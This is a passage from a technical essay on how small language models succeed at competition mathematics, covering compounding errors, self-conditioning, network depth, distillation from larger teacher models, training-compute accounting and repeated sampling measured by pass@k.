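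The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the larger models completed clearly more turns before making a mistake. Even Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, so its average accuracy per turn was at most about 95.5%. At a steady 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

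The models had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up each number. Part of the small models' deficit came from formatting. Qwen3-8B was often marked wrong for writing a whole sum, such as 39 + 51 = 90, where the rules allowed only the total.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

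Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and scaling up the models did not remove it. Models learn in pretraining to continue a text as it began, so they are likely to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

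Self-conditioning doesn't explain why the small models' runs ended sooner, because a run counted as failed at its first mistake, when there were no earlier mistakes for the model to imitate. It matters more in ordinary mathematics, where a model can still recover from a mistake.

Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched on showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to aim for correct answers rather than likely continuations. It may also be because the software removed their earlier thinking from the conversation, so they approached each turn afresh. That removal wouldn't protect a model within one long solution, where all its earlier reasoning stays in view. Telling models to recheck their totals helped little. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of space, and the Qwen3 thinking models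 sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Small models seem limited in their ability to recover from a bad start. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B on MATH problems with a flawed first step already written. One solution began by giving each angle of a regular polygon with $n$ sides as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved 41% of 100 problems from scratch and 19% of 100 problems with a flawed start. If the two sets were equally hard, the flawed first step reduced the model's correct answers by more than half.

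Including flawed starts in the training raised the second score to 24% and left the first at 41%. With only 100 problems, the 5-point gain could easily be due to chance. Amjith and colleagues also capped answers at 1,024 tokens during training, which leaves little room to reconsider earlier steps. Limite's answers to AIME problems average about 29 times that limit.

### Two easy problems in a row

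*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest test of $p^n$ in mathematics. The test joins 1,200 pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one pair, the first question is about 27 unicorns, a third of which live in the Scottish Highlands. Two thirds of those are female, so the answer, the number of female Scottish unicorns, is 6. The second question uses that answer as the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

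A model that solves 90% of the first questions and 90% of the second should solve 81% of the pairs. Most models solved fewer pairs than this calculation predicts, and the shortfall was generally largest for small and inexpensive models. Hosseini and colleagues compared a cheaper and a more expensive model in each of four families. The cheaper models scored about the same or slightly lower on GSM8K, but their shortfall on the pairs was 2 to 12 times as large.

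Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored above 80% on the much harder MATH test but solved fewer than 60% of the pairs. Even a score of only 80% on the single questions would have predicted 64% on the pairs. The 72-billion-parameter version did far better on the pairs, although the two models had nearly the same GSM8K score.

Leakage is an unlikely cause, because most models did about as well on the altered second questions alone as on the originals. Some models missed details in the first question, such as "each" or "per month", when a second one followed it. Others answered the first question correctly and then made mistakes in the second. Adding an unrelated question did little harm, so much of the difficulty came from carrying a result forward, as with the running total.

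These results also show that some of the progress small models made on GSM8K in 2024 through better training data was narrower than it looked. Fine-tuning for chat raised their GSM8K scores much more than their scores on the pairs. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, its score on the pairs began falling at some point after 100 training steps, while its GSM8K score kept rising. Limite and VibeThinker-3B probably chain steps much better than those models did, because competition problems require it.

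### Misread questions and missing plans

Some solutions fail at the outset because the model misunderstands the question. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* compares two versions of Llama-3.1, with 8 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o described the errors in their solutions, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 39 types. The larger model made about half as many errors (65,401 against 127,696). Misunderstandings of the question fell by two thirds, from roughly 17,300 (13.56% of all errors) to 5,600 (8.58%), while all other errors fell by 46%. Inconsistent substitution of variables, which is close to the tracking problem in the running-total task, nearly disappeared in the larger models.

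A model may also understand the question but not know how to proceed. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 38 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 that Qwen3-8B had failed with its thinking mode off. When given a list of sub-goals written by GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, Qwen3-8B solved 17 of the problems at least once in eight attempts. With a list meant for a different problem, it solved 5. Adding the correct answer to each sub-goal brought no further improvement (15 solved). On these problems, finding the steps was apparently harder for the model than carrying them out, which is the only part the $p^n$ formula covers.

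In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested six models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, on 354 competition-style problems. On 33 to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every sub-goal it was tested on but never the whole problem, even when the prompt included the answers to all the sub-goals. Removing likely grading errors lowers these shares to 24 to 37%. They are high partly because the researchers had selected problems on which the base version of Qwen3-8B failed in this way.

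The paper's title overstates the findings, because the final step, which combines the other results, was never tested separately. Its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem, so testing it would have revealed the solution. A model that has the answer to every other step and still fails the problem probably fails at that last step. This would fit a version of the formula in which the chance of success varies widely between steps.

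Larger models didn't always solve more of the problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, solved 45.5% of them at least once in eight unaided attempts, compared with 40.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. DeepSeek-V3.1 was slightly more accurate on a single attempt (28.4% against 25.7%).

### Depth and written steps

The number of layers in a network limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it writes the next token. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. Wider layers let the model do more at once, but they don't lengthen this sequence.

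Writing out steps lets a model do more computation in sequence. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer and can influence everything that follows. Limite has 48 layers, so it can perform at most 48 layers of computation in sequence before its first token, but about 1.4 million over a solution of 30,000 tokens.

Written steps make a large difference in practice. When Sinha and colleagues gave models several words to add up in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably manage four without written steps, despite its 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason at length, managed more than 100.

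The number of layers can still matter when a model writes out its steps. In another *Physics of Language Models* paper, Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu trained small networks from scratch on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. When both wrote out their steps, a network with 16 layers and a width of 576 solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and a width of 1,920, though the shallower network was twice as large.

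Their explanation is that the networks do some of the planning before writing the first step. The problems contain many irrelevant quantities, and the trained networks almost always calculated only the ones they needed. To choose a useful first quantity, a network must trace the dependencies back from the question, and each link requires more sequential work. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the networks' internal values and found that the networks had identified the necessary quantities before they began to write. A model that could write out its plan first would probably depend less on depth, but the training solutions in this experiment contained only the calculations.

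Davis (2024) rejects most of the paper's conclusions in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*. The math problems Davis criticizes repeat a single sentence pattern, and their arithmetic starts again from 0 after 22. Davis points out that seven children with 20 cookies each would then have 2 cookies in total. Davis also argues that the paper's later qualifications leave its claim about depth with no relevance to real language models.

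The problems are too unusual to support conclusions about ordinary word problems. The comparison between deep and wide networks is less affected, because both learned from the same data. It is unknown whether the result carries over to models thousands of times larger, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4.

Allen-Zhu and Li's result is compatible with OpenAI's scaling laws, although their conference slides present it as refuting the view that "only size matters", which they attribute to those laws. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape had little effect on how well it predicted web text, and most words in web text don't require a long chain of deductions.

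Limite's design favors depth over width. It has 48 layers and a width of only 1,280, whereas Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, has 32 layers. Prignano and colleagues hypothesize that hard mathematics benefits from more sequential operations, but they publish no results for a shallower model of the same size. Limite's scores are therefore consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it. The extra layers also make each token slower to produce, because they must run one after another.

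### Trading size for time

A small model that writes a long solution can use as much computation as a large model that writes a short one. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Limite has 1.04 billion parameters and writes an average of 29,863 tokens per AIME 2026 problem, or about $6.2\times10^{13}$ operations. A 300-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about $4.2\times10^{13}$.

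The table extends the estimate to harder tests, including BeyondAIME, ByteDance's set of problems harder than AIME. The fourth column shows how long an answer a 70-billion-parameter model could write with the same computation.

| Test | Limite's mean length (tokens) | Operations | Equivalent length at 70B (tokens) | Limite's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 29,863 | $6.2\times10^{13}$ | 444 | 94.0% |
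| HMMT Feb. 2026 | 44,297 | $9.2\times10^{13}$ | 658 | 83.6% |
| BeyondAIME | 52,387 | $1.1\times10^{14}$ | 778 | 74.3% |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 68,002 | $1.4\times10^{14}$ | 1,010 | 25.1% |
| Apex Shortlist | 75,007 | $1.6\times10^{14}$ | 1,114 | 50.8% |

These figures leave out attention, the part of each layer that compares a new token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as a solution grows. Limite limits this increase by restricting 36 of its 48 layers to the last 1,024 tokens. Based on its published dimensions, attention still adds roughly 50% to the computation for an average AIME solution and more than doubles it on the Apex Shortlist. With attention included, an AIME solution takes a little over twice as much computation as the 300-token answer.

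Models that use equal computation can also take different amounts of time to answer. Limite has to write its tokens in order, so at 100 tokens a second an average AIME solution would take five minutes. A larger model that answered in 300 tokens would take three seconds at the same speed, although it would usually be slower per token.

An intermediate version of Limite, from before its reinforcement learning, scored higher when it was allowed to write longer answers. When Prignano and colleagues raised the limit from 61,440 to 126,976 tokens without changing the model's parameters, its score rose from 83.5% to 91.3% on AIME 2026 and from 21.8% to 34.5% on the Apex Shortlist. The number of solutions generated at once also differed, but this is unlikely to explain gains of that size.

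Longer solutions aren't always much better. With the higher limit, the first round of reinforcement learning cut the average AIME solution from 32,800 tokens to 19,502, but the score fell by less than 3 points.

Between that round and the finished model, solutions to Apex Shortlist problems nearly doubled in length and the score rose from 35.2% to 50.8%. Solutions to ArXivMath's research questions also nearly doubled in length, from 34,097 to 68,002 tokens, but the score fell from 26.1% to 25.1%. The model had more training between the two versions, so the longer solutions may not have caused the Apex gain. Missing knowledge of the literature could again explain why the ArXivMath score did not improve with the same extra training and a similar increase in length.

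Large models can write long solutions too, so trading size for time gives small models only a temporary advantage. When Sinha and colleagues let models reason in writing and gave them ten words to add on each turn, the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models again kept going for more turns than the smaller ones.

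## Learning from larger models

Most small models that learned to write long solutions did so by imitating solutions written by a stronger model. This method, called distillation, produced the largest jump in Limite's training, from 17% to 82% on AIME 2026. It also complicates the argument for data quality, because the quality of a solution written by a large model depends partly on that model's size.

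### Two ways to copy a teacher

The simpler method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher solves many problems, the developer usually throws out the solutions with wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest. At each position the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\ln q(x),$$

where $x$ is the token the teacher wrote and $q(x)$ is the probability the student gave it.

The second method also uses the probabilities that the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't write. If $p(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$, the loss is

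$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a).$$

Suppose a solution could begin with "First", "Let" or "To", and the teacher happened to write "First". Training raises or lowers the student's score for each word in proportion to the word's target probability minus the student's current probability for it.

| Word | Student | Target from text | Push | Target from probabilities | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
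| First | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Let | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| To | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The student's loss is 1.61 on the text and 1.40 on the teacher's probabilities. Training on the text alone lowers the student's probability of starting with "Let", even though the teacher assigns that opening a reasonable probability. Training on the teacher's probabilities doesn't change the student's probability for "Let". A student could also learn from text that "Let" is a good opening, but only by seeing many solutions that start in different ways.

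Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) allowed a mixture of the two losses in *Distillation Scaling Laws* but found that the second alone did about as well. The second loss requires the teacher's token probabilities, which companies with closed models rarely release in full, and the two models normally have to split text into the same tokens. Text generated by the teacher is much easier to get, and most small reasoning models have learned from it. Raschka points out that training on this text isn't distillation in the traditional sense, though nearly everyone now calls it that.

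### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it, mainly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples from R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning samples and 200,000 covered other tasks, such as writing and role-play. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models.

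The table's scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek's two large models come from DeepSeek's paper. *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of notes on that paper, gives the scores of the three smaller students, and *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B*, a page from the hosting company DeepInfra, gives the last score.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, without long reasoning | 671B | 39.2% |
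| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 79.8% |
| R1's student, from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5B | 28.9% |
| R1's student, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7B | 55.5% |
| R1's student, from Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 69.7% |
| R1's student, from Qwen2.5-32B | 32B | 72.6% |

On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored three times as high as GPT-4o, and the 7-billion-parameter student beat DeepSeek-V3, which has almost a hundred times as many parameters. The test was online before DeepSeek trained these models, so leakage may have inflated their scores, but it is unlikely to explain differences this large. *A Technical Study into 0.5B Reasoning Language Models* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists the 7B student at 92.8% on MATH-500, against 79.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the same base model.

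Willison (2025) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who was most surprised by how few samples it took to teach other models to reason. More samples helped further. NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning-Nemotron*, from July 2025, reports that student models trained on several million R1 solutions far surpassed DeepSeek's original student models.

DeepSeek also tried skipping the teacher and running reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to *Chapter 13 of DeepSeek-R1*, a summary of the paper, this took more than 10,000 training steps. The resulting model performed worse than the 32B student trained to imitate R1. DeepSeek concluded that a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning alone needs enormous computing power and "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the result the same way.

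This is the best direct evidence that a small model learns something from a large teacher that it would struggle to learn alone. But it is one run by one company, and the training methods also differed, since R1 had started from thousands of worked examples and gone through several rounds of training. Two months later Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which is the same size as DeepSeek's test model and also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. *Compact Reasoning*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that QwQ-32B beat R1 on some benchmarks. Alibaba didn't disclose the training data, so QwQ-32B may have had a teacher too. Either way, DeepSeek's run doesn't show the limit of what a 32B model can reach.

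### When a stronger teacher is a worse one

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that very small student models can learn less from long or sophisticated solutions than from shorter or simpler ones. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH training problems, varying only the source of the solutions.

One comparison was between long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, with frequent backtracking, and short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other was between solutions by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter one. The score is an average over GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023 (an easier competition than AIME), AIME 2024 and a set of olympiad problems. A negative number in the table means that the shorter solutions, or the smaller teacher, worked better.

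| Student | Long minus short solutions | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap and say that it affects models of up to 3 billion parameters. The table supports this for long solutions but not quite for large teachers. Both 3B students did slightly better with the larger teacher, so the reversal stops somewhere between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The trend with size is much more convincing than any single row, because several of the individual differences could be chance. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems,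 each model answered each problem once, and the standard error of each average is about 2 points.

One remedy is to train on a mixture of long and short solutions, with one long solution for every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 40.3% when trained on only long solutions, 43.4% on only short ones and 45.9% on the mixture. Mixing solutions from large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8%, compared with just under 40% for either teacher alone. The gains for Llama-3.2-3B were about 2 points.

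The performance of models distilled from R1 is hard to reconcile with a firm size limit. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on solutions from a 32B model distilled from R1, and it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek's 1.5B model, half that size, solved 29% of them after training on equally long solutions from R1 itself. DeepSeek used about a hundred times as many samples and started from a model that Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics. Both differences probably matter. Li and colleagues found that the disadvantage of long solutions was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than for the general model of the same size. They also found that the tokens whose ranking changed most in training were words such as "wait" and "But". After a few thousand examples, a small model may imitate the wording of careful reasoning without yet being able to reason carefully.

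Busbridge and colleagues found a related effect, the capacity gap, in a much more controlled setting. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on ordinary web text, with the students learning from the teachers' token probabilities. As the teacher improved, the student improved at first and then got worse. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only through its loss, and that the capacity gap depends on how that loss compares with the loss the student could reach by itself. On this account, a student trained for longer can use a better teacher, which fits the difference between DeepSeek's results and those of Li and colleagues. However, the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues did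 not measure mathematics.

### Better solutions that teach less

A teacher's solutions can also be too unlike the student's own. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt 100,000 problems eight times each. It solved about 34,000 of them at least once, and they kept one correct solution to each. They then built other sets of solutions to the same problems and trained the model on each set in turn. A reward model rated how good the solutions looked.

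| Solutions | Quality rating | Perplexity for the student | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.1% |
| The student's own, improved by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.1% |
| From the original dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.3% |
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.0% |

The student model learned less from data with higher ratings, so the most effective data was its own output, lightly edited by GPT-5.2, rather than output from another small model.

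Qian and colleagues blame GPT-5.2's writing style. The model wrote denser formulas and left out numbered lists and failed attempts, so the student had to learn a new way of writing along with the mathematics. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 1.52 means the student typically gave the next token a probability of about 66%, and 2.69 means about 37%.

One example is a puzzle about the ages of Anna and Kati, who is in high school. The student model derived the equation $5a = 8k - 3$, tried $k = 13$, 14 and 15 without success, and found $a = 25$ at $k = 16$. The correct equation is $5a = 8k + 5$, which gives $a = 25$ at $k = 15$. The student model's answer was right by luck, so the faulty solution went into its training data. GPT-5.2 corrected the equation but also replaced the trial and error with a short divisibility argument.

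To separate the effect of correcting errors from the effect of changing the style, Qian and colleagues asked for corrections that kept the student's manner of writing. The average rose to 39.1%, the best in the study, with a large Qwen model as the editor, and to 38.2% with GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that corrections help when they preserve the student's style. Perplexity can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.2's style-preserving corrections led to an average 4 points higher than its ordinary ones did, although their perplexity was hardly lower (1.78 versus 1.85).

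The result also depends on the training method. The scores above come from dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student already gives that token. A token with a probability of 2% therefore gets a fiftieth of its usual weight. As a result, the method gives less weight to the tokens on which the teacher differs from the student. The next table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning.

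| Student | Dynamic: own solutions | Dynamic: GPT-5.2's | Ordinary: own solutions | Ordinary: GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.1 | 30.0 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 36.6 | 31.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 19.1 | 16.7 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

In Qian and colleagues' experiments, all four students learned more from their own solutions with dynamic fine-tuning, but only two did with ordinary fine-tuning, which most developers use. Dynamic fine-tuning gave higher scores in every case, though, so a developer would have reason to prefer it. The scores are probably noisier than the paper suggests. It describes them as averages over 16 attempts, but every AIME score is a multiple of 3.3, which is what a single attempt at 30 problems would give.

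The study also used only problems the student could already solve. This is a larger limitation, because the main reason to use a strong teacher is to get solutions to the other two thirds. Qian and colleagues discuss contrary evidence from OpenMathInstruct-2, a 2024 dataset whose developers found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama learned more from a strong model's solutions than from the same number of solutions by a weak one. Qian and colleagues suggest that the dataset's uniform, concise format had removed most of the difference in style. They may be right, but they didn't test this explanation.

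### Limite's teachers

Limite's main teacher, VibeThinker-3B, was only three times its size. The teacher generated 5.5 million solutions to public problems, about 26 billion tokens, and Limite learned from the teacher's 32 highest token probabilities at each position. Prignano and colleagues dropped solutions that did not match the reference answer, unless a judge model found the solution sound and the reference wrong. They also dropped solutions in which VibeThinker-3B gave up and guessed, which they identified by phrases such as "I'll just go with".

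Two more rounds of teaching followed. The first used pairs of solutions to train Limite to prefer Qwen3-32B's over those of the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B. In the last, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, solved new problems in the areas where Limite was still weak. The table gives scores in percent before and after each round. Scores fell between the second and third rows, during two rounds of reinforcement learning.

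| Teacher | AIME 2026 | Apex Shortlist | ArXivMath May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 16.9 → 81.8 | – → 25.3 | – → 20.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 → 91.3 | 25.3 → 34.5 | 20.5 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.8 models | 87.0 → 91.4 | 30.1 → 43.4 | 25.9 → 23.5 |

The larger models don't account for all of these gains. Limite could write only 8,192 tokens per problem in the test where it scored 16.9%, but almost 127,000 in the others. With a limit of about 61,000 tokens, the second round added less than 2 points on AIME. The last round also included Limite's own solutions and some proofs, and Prignano and colleagues averaged the model with earlier versions of itself. Even so, Limite had reached 91% on AIME before its first round of reinforcement learning, less than 3 points below its final score.

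VibeThinker-3B also learned from teachers, which Xu and colleagues describe only as "strong teacher models". Xu and colleagues had the teachers solve each problem several times, and used the most common answer as the reference when a problem had none. They kept several correct solutions per problem instead of only the best one, so that the student would learn different ways to solve it. In a second stage, they kept only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that the older VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong at least 75% of the time. Near the end of training, VibeThinker-3B also learned from good solutions that earlier versions of itself had generated.

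Limite, a 1-billion-parameter model, learned from a 3-billion-parameter model that had itself learned from unnamed strong models. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a very small student may find a middle-sized teacher easier to follow, but nobody has compared Limite with a version taught directly by a large model.

### What the compute figure leaves out

Prignano and colleagues estimate that Limite's training took $1.71\times10^{21}$ operations, ten to a thousand times fewer than the training of models that match its AIME score. The estimate uses the formula $6ND$ and covers Limite's own pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning, but excludes reinforcement learning and the training of any teacher model.

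Busbridge and colleagues offer a way to count the teacher. In simplified form, the total for a student with $N_S$ parameters and a teacher with $N_T$ is

$$C \approx 6N_SD_S + a\cdot 2N_TD_S + b\cdot 6N_TD_T,$$

where $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student learns from, $D_T$ is the number the teacher learned from, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of the teacher's running and training that we charge to the student.

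Generating 26 billion tokens with the teacher, VibeThinker-3B, took about $1.6\times10^{20}$ operations, which adds 9% to Limite's total, before counting attention and discarded solutions. Training the teachers took far more compute. Prignano and colleagues' chart places VibeThinker-3B among the models that took at least ten times Limite's compute, even though for that model the chart counts only the coding stage of the base model's training. Based on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3, training Qwen3-32B took about $6.9\times10^{24}$ operations, some 4,000 times Limite's total.

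It would be unreasonable to count all of Qwen3-32B's training compute toward Limite, since Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B for general use and Limite learned from about 18,000 pairs of its solutions. But there is no obviously correct share to count, and Limite's total changes by a factor of thousands depending on the share chosen. The published figure fairly represents what it takes to make Limite when its teacher models already exist, but gives little indication of how much compute it takes to produce this ability from scratch.

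### Is data quality just borrowed scale?

The objection to the data-quality view is that good data for small models comes mostly from large models, so the small models' performance still depends on the large models' size. For example, GPT-3.5 generated the synthetic textbooks and exercises for phi-1, o3-mini generated the reasoning for Phi-4-reasoning, and other small models were trained on output from R1, Qwen and unnamed models. DeepSeek's 32B experiment also suggests that small models depend on larger ones, because the smaller model did worse when it had to find good solutions itself.

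Busbridge and colleagues also found that, once they counted the teacher's training, a student never did better than a model of the same size trained on ordinary text with the same total compute. Distillation saved compute only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. Their comparison assumes that there is enough ordinary text to learn from. This is reasonable for web pages but not for mathematics, because people have never written down billions of tokens of their false starts and corrections on competition problems, so a model has to generate that data.

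A good reply to the objection is that distillation changes a small model's parameters but doesn't add any. If a model with one billion parameters can solve 94% of AIME problems after copying a teacher, then one billion parameters are enough to hold the skill. The teacher's scale explains how someone found the right training text, but not why the small model can use it. Anyone who thought hard mathematics strictly required a large network would have expected the small model to fail.

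A student model can also outperform its teacher. Limite finished 4.6 points ahead of VibeThinker-3B, one of its teachers, on HMMT and 4.4 points ahead on the Apex Shortlist, though by then it had also been trained with other teachers and reinforcement learning. When it had been distilled only from VibeThinker-3B, it was 12 points behind that model on AIME. Some of the information in distilled data also comes from outside the teacher. When a developer discards every solution that misses a known answer, the filtered data includes information from those answers, which people often supplied.

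Learning from larger models works best for competition problems. On ArXivMath, which tests research questions, Limite remained 4.7 points behind VibeThinker-3B and 32 behind GLM 5.2, and training on solutions from the Qwen3.8 models didn't help. Small models can learn methods from larger models more easily than facts. If research questions depend on knowledge of the literature, a few million solutions to other problems would teach a small model little of it.

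### Small models without a stronger teacher

The objection would be considerably weaker if a small model scored high on a recent AIME without learning from a stronger one, but there is no clear example so far. Llama-2 7B, which learned from public text, failed most grade-school problems. Qian and colleagues' 1.5B student learned mostly from itself, with GPT-5.2 cleaning up the solutions, and solved 10% of AIME 2024.

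Very large models evidently don't need a teacher at this stage. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 with the same 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Small models can be taught to reason this way, but whether they can also learn it by reinforcement learning alone is still an open question.

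Someone could test this by repeating Limite's training using only text and solutions written by people or by models with at most a billion parameters. If the new model still scored above 90% on AIME, then larger models made Limite's training easier but don't explain its score. DeepSeek's experiment makes a much lower score more likely, perhaps closer to the 17% that Limite scored before training with its first teacher model.

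## Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Llama-2 7B failed most grade-school problems in Meta's tests, but a lightly fine-tuned version solves nearly all of them given enough tries. Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned the model on up to 960,000 synthetic problems, had the lightly fine-tuned version answer each question 256 times and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. It scored 97.7% on GSM8K and 72.0% on MATH. GPT-4's published scores, with one answer per question, were 92.0% and 42.5%.

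If a small model produces the right answer in at least one of its attempts, part of its gap with frontier models is a lack of reliability. A developer can try to pick out the right attempt, or train the model to get it right the first time. Both methods help, but so far neither has brought the accuracy of a model's single final answer close to the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

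### What 256 attempts measure

Researchers usually estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, with a formula from work on code generation. They generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only wrong answers. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. When $k$ equals $n$, as in Li and colleagues' test, a question scores 1 if any attempt is correct and 0 otherwise.

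A model can score very high on this measure while failing almost every time. If it has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 256 is

$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.994.$$

The model that Li and colleagues sampled scored 49.5% on GSM8K and 7.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH when it gave one answer per problem. If it had a 7.9% chance of solving each MATH problem on every attempt, it would have solved practically all of them within 256 attempts. It left 28% unsolved, so its chances must vary widely between problems. For a problem it missed 256 times, its chance per attempt is probably below about 1.2%.

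Li and colleagues sampled versions of Llama-2 fine-tuned on about 7,500 worked problems for each test, rather than the base model, which scored far lower in Meta's tests. The single-answer scores match those of the versions trained on questions and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo. The team assumes, citing earlier work, that fine-tuning adds no capability, so that the 256-attempt score reflects what Llama-2 learned in pretraining. But training on thousands of solutions from a much stronger model is also a small-scale form of distillation, and some of the ability may have come from those solutions.

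One of their results does support the assumption. As they added fine-tuning data, pass@256 hardly changed but the share of correct attempts rose steeply, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They estimate that the 7B model's accuracy per step on GSM8K rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000.

### Latent ability or luck?

Faulty reasoning can end in the right number, so a correct answer among 256 attempts doesn't prove that the model can solve the problem by valid reasoning. If wrong solutions to a problem reach the right answer 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 will reach it. AIME answers are harder to guess because they range from 0 to 999, but 256 blind guesses would still include the right one 23% of the time. Li and colleagues graded only final answers, so an unknown part of the 97.7% is luck.

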